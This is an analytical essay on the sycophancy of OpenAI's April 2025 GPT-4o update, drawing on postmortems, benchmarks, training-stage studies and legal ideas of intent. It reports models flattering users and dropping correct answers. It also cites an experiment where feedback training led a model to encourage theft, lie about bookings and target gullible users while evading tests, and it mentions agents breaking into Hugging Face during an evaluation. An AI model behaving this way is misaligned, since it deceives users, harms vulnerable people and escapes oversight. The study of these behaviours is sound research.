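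OpenAI now publishes work on related problems instead. In August 2025 it was still researching how to measure emotional dependency. By October it had a set of test conversations for emotional reliance, which it introduced in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It has since added simulated users who keep pressing over a long conversation. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, lists another mental health benchmark. That card and November's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both include a deception test named "Blocker Deception".

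These tests catch some sycophancy but don't replace a test for it. The mental health conversations might well expose a model that congratulates someone for giving up their medication. But a model could pass a test of emotional reliance and still call a terrible business idea genius, because excessive praise doesn't necessarily make people dependent.

The most important promise was that behaviour could block a launch. OpenAI has since taken two steps on safety, which could already block a launch in April 2025. Neither shows that the company would now stop a model because its experts found it too flattering. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI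 also introduced alignment tests that a new model has to pass before most staff can use it.

The August 2026 update is a closer test of the promise. The table shows what share of each model's messages complied with OpenAI's policies in deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users, according to OpenAI. Sol and Luna are the two models released that month.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
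|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.911 |

The share of messages that broke the self-harm policy tripled between the June update and Sol, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the worsening statistically significant and launched anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. It had said the same in May, when GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though not by a statistically significant amount.

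OpenAI had a better argument for releasing its model in August 2026 than in April 2025. Its online experiments now measured harmful replies, whereas the A/B tests of HH had measured whether people were pleased. The simulated users are also far more hostile than most real ones, and Sol still did better on self-harm than the May version had. But OpenAI had promised to block launches based on proxy measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In this case, a proxy measurement got markedly worse while the online results looked good. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy afterwards.

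## Did the sycophancy begin with the April update?

OpenAI's postmortems explain why ChatGPT became more sycophantic in late April 2025. If GPT-4o was already flattering people in March, the postmortems can explain only part of its sycophancy, because the thumbs signal that OpenAI added in April may have caused a jump but cannot have started the behaviour.

If the sycophancy began before April, that would complicate all three readings. Neither a bad combination of changes in April nor one bad launch decision that month can explain sycophancy in March. Anyone who blames OpenAI's metrics would have to show that similar metrics also shaped the earlier versions.

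### Signs of trouble before 25 April

In a post on 27 April, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote, Altman blamed the sycophancy on "the last couple of" updates, not only on HH, which OpenAI had finished rolling out two days earlier. OpenAI's release notes show that the previous GPT-4o update came out on 27 March. That update was GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic. They cite no source for this and may have inferred it from Altman's post, so their article may not be independent evidence.

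Some users had noticed a change as well. On 25 April, only a day after the rollout of HH began, one user complained to Altman that the model had felt like a yes-man "lately". CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* quotes a user who wrote in late March that ChatGPT used to answer "neutrally and cold" and now talked "like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids". That complaint is about tone, and a chatty model isn't necessarily a flattering one. But eWeek, covering the rollback, also wrote that the problem seemed to stem from the 27 March update.

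The emails that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received in March may point to an even earlier start. The senders wrote that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had alerted the company to "this new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

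For most of March, ChatGPT was running the GPT-4o version that OpenAI released on 29 January. Unless all the emails arrived in the last few days of the month, some were about conversations with a version older than GG. They also came before 10 April, when ChatGPT began drawing on a user's whole chat history, so that form of memory cannot explain them. The emails are poor evidence of how common the behaviour was, because ChatGPT was growing quickly and more users send more strange emails. Still, Kwon remembered the behaviour as new, and one family's lawsuit concerns conversations about suicide that began in March.

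### Which version OpenAI restored

How much GG matters depends on whether OpenAI went back to it, and the sources conflict on this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it did. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI instead restored a version from 20 November 2024.

OpenAI never named the version it restored. In its short postmortem, it referred to "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", which could mean the version of 27 March or the one from November. In the longer postmortem, it described a rollback to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and in its release notes it said it had reverted "the most recent update". Undoing only that update would have returned ChatGPT to the March version. To return to the November version, OpenAI would have had to undo the March and January updates as well.

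GG is therefore the much more likely answer. The mistake, if it is one, could plausibly have come from how OpenAI released GG. It offered the model to outside developers under a label that always points to the newest ChatGPT version, and said a permanently dated copy would follow in the coming weeks. Someone looking up the latest dated GPT-4o at the end of April might well have found the November version.

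If OpenAI restored GG, the company has probably published a sycophancy score for it without saying so. The release notes list only one change to GPT-4o between the rollback and GPT-5's launch in August, an edit to its instructions about generating images. Unless OpenAI made changes it didn't list, the GPT-4o in GPT-5's system card was probably GG or something very close to it. That GPT-4o scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5's fast model on OpenAI's own test, though OpenAI had called GG more balanced.

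### GPT-4o beside other companies' models

Independent tests can at least show whether GPT-4o was unusual. For their 2025 study of advice, Cheng and colleagues built a two-part test called ELEPHANT. In the first part, they put 3,027 open-ended requests for advice to eight models and measured how often each model reassured the user, hedged its advice, suggested only ways of coping and accepted the assumptions in the question. Averaged over the four habits, GPT-4o scored 0.83 to 0.84, about the same as three Llama models from Meta and two models from Mistral. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 0.61. The human replies averaged about 0.30.

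The second part used 4,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had blamed half of the writers. The table shows what some of the models did when they could answer only with a verdict.

| Model | Excused a writer the forum had blamed | Blamed a writer the forum had excused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45% | 15% |
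| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |

When GPT-4o disagreed with the forum, it was too lenient about nine times in ten. Gemini condemned almost half of the people the forum thought innocent, although it looks candid in the first column. GPT-4o had the highest overall agreement with the forum of the eight models.

Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API and didn't specify a dated version, so their results can't show what changed between March and April. The results do suggest that GPT-4o was about as sycophantic as most of its competitors when giving advice.

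SycEval, a test that Aaron Fanous and colleagues published in February 2025, is more useful for dating the behaviour because it came out before both GG and HH. The researchers had three companies' models answer questions, then disputed the answers with rebuttals that ranged from a simple objection to one with a citation. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that the models changed their answers 58.2% of the time overall, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which are not a fault. GPT-4o changed its answers less often than Gemini, the reverse of the ELEPHANT ranking, so a model can evidently hold to its answer on a medical question and still wrongly approve of how a user treated someone.

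The third test came after the rollback. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play a user who was drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, split equally between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and between the ChatGPT website and the API. Two research assistants rated the strength of each instance of praise or sycophancy from 1 to 3.

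| Model | ChatGPT website | API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.66 | 1.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The table gives the average sycophancy per turn. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the API tests in early October 2025, more than five months after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, GPT-4o was still more than twice as sycophantic as GPT-5, so withdrawing HH had clearly not solved the problem. However, each figure comes from only 14 conversations, and the two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41). The lower figure for GPT-4o on the website may also reflect OpenAI's practice of diverting sensitive conversations to a different model.

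How researchers access a model affects how much sycophancy they find. Klem and Peters ran parts of ELEPHANT on 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and generally found more sycophancy on the consumer websites than through the APIs. DeepSeek was an exception. When the researchers told it about the same quarrel from each side in turn, it excused both people 82% of the time through the API and 43% on the website. ELEPHANT's figures for GPT-4o could therefore overstate or understate the sycophancy that ChatGPT's users saw.

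None of these tests compares successive versions of GPT-4o on the same prompts, but they show that sycophancy was common across the industry and that GPT-4o had it both before GG and after HH. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a later experiment in which people discussed 30 kinds of decision with a chatbot that imitated consumer products and ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported what the person was already inclined to do.

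### Where sycophancy enters training

OpenAI doesn't release copies of its models from partway through training, but some developers do. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from five families: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. Some were base models, which have had only pre-training. Others had also been through supervised fine-tuning, or through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The rest were finished releases.

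The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a line such as "I think the answer is B" where B was wrong. They measured the model's lead, the logarithm of the probability of its own answer divided by the probability of the suggested one. The amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead is its push. A model switches to the suggested answer only if

push ≥ lead.

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%. Its own answer has a lead of ln 8, or about 2.1, so a push of 1 won't change it. Another model, with probabilities of 45% and 30%, has a lead of only 0.4, so the same push will change its answer. Both give the user's opinion equal weight, but someone who only counted changed answers would call the second more sycophantic.

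Measured this way, every base model already deferred to claims in the question. The base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind for each base model and the finished models built from it, across four sets of questions, and the direction was the same in 196 of 200 cases. Later training mostly made models surer of their answers, multiplying the typical lead by two to twenty.

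Giving in to pushback had a different origin. When a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. The finished models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. This weakness was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then made it worse in OLMo 2 and milder in Tülu 3.

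Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion using SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They ran three tests of sycophancy at each stage, including a version of ELEPHANT. The ELEPHANT results, as the percentage of replies that were sycophantic, were:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
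| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Across all three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase was in how often OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions, which rose by 11.7 points in a final stage that rewarded answers whose correctness could be checked automatically. Training can apparently make a model more agreeable even when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

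The two studies got different results for base models under pressure. When Yang and colleagues disputed correct answers with arguments and citations, base models abandoned those answers 59% to 78% of the time. An argument gives a model more reason to change its answer than a bare objection does, which may explain the difference. Base models are also bad at conversation, so these tests suit them poorly. But both studies found substantial sycophancy before preference training.

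GPT-4o could likewise have learned much of its agreeableness from the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning, before OpenAI rewarded it for a single thumbs-up. This is still a guess, because the open models are far smaller than GPT-4o probably is. Neither study measured the kind of extravagant praise that made HH notorious, or tested a reward based on clicks from a chatbot's own users.

### What an earlier start does to the three readings

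These results best support the reading that training produced the behaviour by accident. Sycophancy appears in models from many companies, at several stages of training, and it is unlikely that all of those developers wanted it. But the results also cast doubt on OpenAI's own account of the accident. If GG was already too sycophantic, the primary reward signal was not holding sycophancy in check as well as OpenAI claimed, and adding the thumbs signal made an existing problem worse.

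Commercial pressure could also explain why sycophancy is so widespread. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta compete for many of the same users, and all have reason to make their chatbots pleasant. But OLMo and Tülu are sycophantic too, and they come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit with no mass-market chatbot to promote. This counts against commercial pressure as the whole explanation. However, Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data for the open models came from leading companies' models that had already had preference training, so the non-profit's models could have picked up habits that benefited those companies.

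Yang and colleagues also object to blaming sycophancy on users' preferences, because developers decide what goes into the training data. That supports the view that companies are responsible for the behaviour, though choosing a dataset is very different from intending a model to flatter users.

OpenAI's release notes give some support to the reading that it chose the behaviour through its metrics. In August 2024, eight months before HH, it announced a GPT-4o update that, according to its experiments and feedback, ChatGPT users "tend to prefer", but admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the new replies differed. OpenAI had also reportedly been training GPT-4o on users' side-by-side choices since before the model's launch. Together, these make a gradual drift towards flattery quite plausible, though neither source shows that the August version was sycophantic.

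If GG was sycophantic, anyone who blames the review process has to account for at least two updates in a row that got past OpenAI's checks, the second after the company's leaders had received the March emails. The lack of a sycophancy test would then look worse, and the launch meeting for HH would matter less, because blocking HH would have left GG in place.

### The choice to keep GG

OpenAI knew GG was too sycophantic when it went back to it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company had decided on the return by Sunday 27 April, and the same day Altman publicly described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. They report that GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding that OpenAI did not want to lose by going back further. On 29 April OpenAI told users they were on a version with "more balanced behavior". GG probably was more balanced than HH, but OpenAI did not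 mention that Altman had just criticised both.

On this account, OpenAI knowingly accepted some sycophancy in exchange for a more capable model. The reporters don't say who gave them this reason, but it fits the release notes, in which OpenAI had advertised GG's better coding and problem-solving. They don't report anyone arguing for GG because it brought people back more often, which is the reason OpenAI's harshest critics would expect. The decision is evidence that OpenAI was willing to tolerate flattery, but not that it wanted any.

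In OpenAI's defence, it may have had no better version than GG to restore. Training a new version takes time, and HH had to be withdrawn immediately. The January version was available, but if some of the March emails were about that version, it may have had the same fault, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to compare it with GG. GG had also just served hundreds of millions of people for four weeks, and engineers ordinarily restore the last version known to run reliably.

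This is a good defence of what OpenAI did that weekend, but a weaker defence of the following three months. The release notes for that period show no update aimed at GPT-4o's sycophancy, even though OpenAI had said on 29 April that it was "actively testing new fixes". In June, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. OpenAI could evidently act fast when its monitoring detected a problem. With GG, it had Altman's opinion and a growing number of strange emails, and it kept the model as ChatGPT's default until August.

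## Could the effect have been foreseen?

By the time users complained about the April 2025 update, researchers had been writing about sycophancy in language models for more than three years. One group had trained a model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and found that it learned to encourage gambling and theft. OpenAI's description of the flattery as unintended means less if the company had good reason to expect it, though foreseeing a result is not necessarily the same as intending it.

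### Early descriptions and tests

In September 2021, Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave. Some are "Saints" who want to help, some are "Schemers" with their own plans, and some are "Sycophants" who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Cotra argued that people who train a powerful model by rating its behaviour are in a similar position, and that they will sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good, which training will then reinforce.

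Cotra was worried about future systems that might fabricate news or secretly release pathogens to win approval, and did not really predict a chatbot overpraising a business plan. But OpenAI gave a similar cause in its first postmortem, too much focus on short-term feedback. Cotra also doubted that punishing sycophancy afterwards would cure it, since a model might learn to hide it better. During the rollback, Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, similarly told Goldman that a company trying to train a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious".

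A year after Cotra's essay, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic described a test for the behaviour in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In their multiple-choice questions, a user gives a short biography that reveals a view on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asks for the model's opinion. A sycophantic model picks the answer that suits the biography. Models trained on human feedback to be helpful did this. Anthropic published the questions, and Georgetown Law later listed them among the public tests for checking a model.

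### What human raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same behaviour in more ordinary tasks, using five assistants: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, and Meta's Llama 2. This paper is separate from the 2026 study of Claude users' ratings.

| What the user did | What the assistants did |
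|---|---|
| Said they liked, or had written, a poem, argument or maths solution | Gave more positive feedback on the same text |
| Questioned a correct answer ("Are you sure?") | Often backed down; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Tentatively suggested a wrong answer | Became less accurate, by up to 27% for Llama 2; GPT-4 held up best |
| Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the error, though they knew the right poet |

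The researchers then asked whether human raters were partly responsible. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the one they preferred. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature mattered:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

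Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of zero gives 50%.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of what people preferred, but the effect was small. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points (an α of about 0.24), so a reply that agreed with the user would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. If agreement and truthfulness had equal weights, raters would have no preference between a reply that gave up truthfulness to agree with the user and a truthful one that disagreed.

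Training on such preferences had mixed results. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes about poets. But when the researchers generated up to 32 replies from another model and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest, two kinds of sycophancy fell. However, on a set of 266 common misconceptions, the preference model scored a persuasively written reply endorsing the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

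Readers of this paper in 2023 had good reason to expect that human approval would push a model towards agreement, but much less reason to expect a dramatic effect.

### An experiment with simulated thumbs

The closest experiment to the April update appeared about five months before it, in November 2024. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on its users' clicks as well as on paid raters' judgements.

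They used simulated users, and each round of training worked like this:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written thousands of opening situations, many with a short profile of the user. In one, a man with high blood pressure asks whether it is too late to give up smoking.
2. Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training, replied.
3. Another language model, usually a second copy of Llama 3, took the user's part and rated the reply from 1 to 10.
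4. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to write more like the first group and less like the second, then started again with the updated model.

In the four kinds of situation, users talked to a chatbot therapist about a temptation, asked whether to try something risky, asked for help with a booking, or raised a political question. In the first set of experiments, every simulated user tended to reward the wrong behaviour.

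Before training, the model nearly always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft, agreeing with extreme political views, and telling people that failed bookings had gone through. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan "clever" and explained how to manage the stock so that nobody would notice.

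### Singling out a few users

Because real users wouldn't all reward terrible advice, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most preferred sound advice, but a minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, still gave high ratings when it encouraged their bad habits. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to give them that encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice.

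As an invented example, suppose that 98% of users rate honest advice 9 and encouragement 4, and the other 2% do the reverse.

| The model's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 4.1 |
| Honest with everyone | 8.9 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 9.0 |

A model that is honest with everyone gets much higher user ratings than one that encourages everyone, but a model that can tell the two groups of users apart gets slightly higher ratings still, and training will keep pushing in that direction. A company that compared only the first two might conclude that its users' ratings favour honesty. In an A/B test, the model that can tell the groups apart would look like a small improvement on the one that is honest with everyone.

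The model could identify susceptible users even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the researchers removed that description and made favourite colour the only difference between the profiles. The model learned that users who liked red would reward bad advice and users who liked blue would not, and it learned this faster than from the original profiles. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer the type of user during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

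### Whether standard tests noticed

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two of the sycophancy tests from the 2023 paper and a well-known test for toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

A likely reason is that the tests and the training covered very different conversations. A model can learn to encourage a gambler without becoming more likely to accept a wrong answer in a quiz.

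The researchers also tried to prevent the harm. They mixed in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training data, but the therapy model remained nearly as harmful. Its scores on the standard tests improved, however, which could have reassured a company that looked only at those. Using GPT-4o mini to discard conversations it judged harmful worked better. But in the booking tasks, this filtering led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and start talking people out of their trips.

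### How the experiment differs from the April update

The biggest difference is the simulated users, which Williams and colleagues designed to reward bad behaviour. Some of the situations were also artificial, such as a booking system that failed every time. The researchers wanted to show that this kind of training could produce manipulation, not to estimate how often it would. Real ChatGPT users also click thumbs-down on wrong answers and broken code, so training on their feedback also favours better answers.

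OpenAI combined the thumbs signal with other rewards, including the primary signal that it believed had been restraining sycophancy. The experiment's closest equivalent was the added safety data, which had little restraining effect. That result is worrying for anyone relying on a second signal to offset the first, but adding a share of safety data to the training set is different from weighting a reward, and OpenAI's primary signal may have been much better at restraining sycophancy.

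The model was also tiny by commercial standards, but greater size doesn't seem to have prevented the behaviour, at least within the range the researchers could test. Google's Gemma 2 learned similar behaviour in all three of its sizes, up to 27 billion parameters.

In one respect, the experiment predicted nearly the opposite of what happened in April. The researchers mainly worried about a model that would treat almost everyone properly and harm a few people unnoticed. HH flattered so many people so blatantly that complaints reached Altman within a day. The experiment's political questions are a better match, because every user in that test rewarded agreement and the model became more agreeable with all of them. Later reports of people whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions look more like the therapy result, but nobody has shown that the model had learned to identify those people.

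The paper anticipated two elements of the update. It warned against training on user feedback and offered its results in the hope that they would be "evidence against its usage". It also warned that a model could come to behave harmfully only towards users with a particular profile, and gave ChatGPT's memory as an example of how the model might know that profile. OpenAI's list of changes in HH begins with user feedback and memory.

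OpenAI had given both this project and the 2023 one free credits to use its models. AI companies hand out such credits widely, so this doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI read either paper. The 2024 paper also based part of its warning on real products. It noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something dangerous had come from companion apps, on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback.

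### What OpenAI had written down

OpenAI's own rules, the Model Spec, show when it began to name sycophancy as a problem. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, dates the first version to May 2024 and revisions to February and April 2025. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, none of its ten default behaviours was about flattery. One was "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which could even encourage a model to leave a user's mistake uncorrected.

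The 12 February 2025 version of the Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, which it said "erodes trust", and stated that the facts in an answer should not change with the user's opinion (OpenAI, 2025). The Decoder mentioned the rule in its headline, *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode" and wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic*. The February version still allowed white lies that helped a conversation along, within limits, but the April version did not.

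OpenAI also seems to have had a way of testing the rule. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the February version, described a new set of difficult prompts for checking how well models followed "each principle" in the Spec, and OpenAI published the prompts. If the set covered each principle, OpenAI had at least a rough test for sycophancy ten weeks before it launched HH. OpenAI could still have lacked a deployment test for sycophancy, as it later admitted, because a company can have a test without requiring new models to pass it. But the prompts make it harder to argue that OpenAI had no means of checking.

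OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update. But the closest thing on record to an internal prediction of what happened is the staff warning about overusing user signals, reported in the article Low reposted. The article's sources are unnamed and spoke after the prediction had come true, and by an "unsafe" model they could have meant several things other than a flattering one.

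### The study with MIT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's research with MIT. The research included surveys, a month-long trial and an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

This finding fits uncomfortably well with the experiment on simulated users, in which a small minority was enough to corrupt the model. People who get emotional with a chatbot won't necessarily reward it for bad advice, but OpenAI knew by March 2025 that it had a small group of unusually attached users whose conversations differed from everyone else's.

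The study focused on voice mode and on how people used ChatGPT, not on how OpenAI trained it, so it was still far from a prediction about the April update. Jason Phang of OpenAI told Platformer for *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* that the findings were "correlations from a preliminary study" and that he didn't want to draw strong conclusions. His colleague Sandhini Agarwal described ChatGPT as mainly a tool for work and hoped the research would encourage companies building chatbot companions to consider people's well-being.

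That view of the product helps explain a claim in the longer postmortem, where OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". OpenAI said it had not seen as much of this use a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. The growth may well have surprised the company, but it must already have known that such users existed, since it had just spent months studying them.

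### "It was foreseen"

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". When it is read alongside an account of the April update, her statement sounds like an accusation that OpenAI knew what HH would do.

Krueger was talking about a broader issue that dated back to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Krueger tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, but some colleagues answered that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

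Krueger described a risk in training chatbots "to engage with people and keep them coming back". She did not mention thumbs-up clicks or flattery in the remarks the reporters quote, and she was speaking in 2025, with hindsight. But the reporters also describe memos and Slack messages from the time of the Replika debate, so the concern already existed then. Her statement is good evidence that OpenAI had long known that an engaging chatbot could harm vulnerable people. It is more relevant to OpenAI's use of return visits to help choose HH than to the reward signal that made HH flattering.

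### A known risk and a specific prediction

OpenAI could fairly reply that all of this concerns a general type of risk, and that nobody had predicted that this mixture of user feedback, memory and fresher data would make GPT-4o this sycophantic. Every reward signal has side effects, or "quirks", as OpenAI put it, so ruling out every signal with a known side effect would leave engineers with none to train with. The thumbs signal also cost nothing to collect, came from the product's users, and could reveal failures that no paid rater would have thought to look for.

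The earlier research gives this reply some support. In the 2023 data, people's preference for agreement was slight, and optimising for it made some kinds of sycophancy rarer. In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly found that the preferred replies in three sets of preference data were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the biggest differences often came where agreeing with the user was the right thing to do. In early 2025, an engineer could reasonably have expected the thumbs signal to make GPT-4o a little more agreeable.

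The reply works as a defence against the charge that OpenAI knew how bad HH would be, but it does much less to justify surprise that HH was more sycophantic at all. The combined effect of several changes may have been unpredictable, but Cotra's argument, the 2023 preference data and the 2024 experiment had already given published reasons to expect that training on users' approval would push a model towards sycophancy.

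OpenAI could also measure the strength of the effect, so it didn't need to predict it from theory. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights on users' heart reactions effectively limited side effects such as their chatbot's repeated goodbyes. Their paper came out in May 2025, too late to help with HH, but comparing a few settings is routine engineering, and OpenAI was already building many versions of GPT-4o.

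Sycophancy might have been harder to measure than critics assume when they fault OpenAI for not testing for it. Georgetown Law lists two public test sets, Anthropic's questions from 2022 and the set from the 2023 paper. In the experiment with simulated users, tests from the 2023 set often failed to detect models that were encouraging theft. If OpenAI had run those tests on HH and seen little change, it might have launched with more confidence.

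But Williams and colleagues also found that when another language model read the replies to the training prompts themselves, it could pick out the obviously harmful ones in the therapy and political conversations. It did worse with subtle manipulation, such as nudging someone out of a booking. HH's flattery was not subtle, so this kind of check would probably have caught it. OpenAI's own testers noticed that something was wrong just by talking to the model.

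## What counts as intent, in ethics and in court

OpenAI called the flattery that followed its April 2025 update unintended, and many of its critics called it deliberate. Both could be right, because people use "intend" for several states of mind. A company might want its chatbot to flatter users, either as an end in itself or to raise a metric the company cares about. It might expect flattery as a by-product of something else it wants. It might see a risk of flattery and go ahead anyway, or miss a risk that a more careful company would have seen.

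### Five things "intended" can mean

The Model Penal Code, a template for American state criminal laws that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

| Role of the flattery | Nearest legal grade | What it would have meant in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Purpose | OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot for its own sake |
| Means to a metric | Purpose | OpenAI wanted flattery because it would bring better ratings or more return visits |
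| Foreseen side effect | Knowledge | OpenAI was practically certain that HH would flatter people, and released it for other reasons |
| Risk consciously disregarded | Recklessness | OpenAI recognised a serious, unjustified risk of flattery and went ahead |
| Something it should have known | Negligence | OpenAI missed a risk that a reasonable company would have noticed |

In civil cases, American courts generally treat a result as intended if the defendant wanted it or was substantially certain it would follow. A foreseen side effect can therefore count as intended in a lawsuit, although many philosophers would say it was not.

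The difference between a means and a side effect matters most to the claim that OpenAI chose the behaviour by choosing its metrics. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), explains it with two bomber pilots. One bombs a school to break the enemy's morale. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing the blast will kill the children in the school next door. If someone evacuates the school, only the first pilot needs a new plan.

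By that test, OpenAI intended flattery as a means only if it would have tried to restore it if HH had stopped flattering users. Nothing on record suggests that it would have. OpenAI wasn't measuring flattery before the launch, and people usually track the things their plans depend on. But it was measuring users' approval and would presumably have changed its plans if approval had fallen, so it did intend to please its users.

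Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that someone can do a thing knowingly under one description and not under another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank. This distinction bears on the possible objection that OpenAI can't claim to have intended to please users without intending to flatter them, because flattery is one way of pleasing people. A manager can intentionally choose the version users prefer without intentionally choosing the version that flatters them, as long as the manager doesn't know they are the same version. Once someone tells the manager, that excuse no longer holds.

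### The April decisions on the scale

The grades apply to particular decisions, and OpenAI made several.

| Decision | Grade, as regards flattery | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding thumbs-up clicks in training | Negligence or recklessness | Whether anyone thought about flattery when setting the weight |
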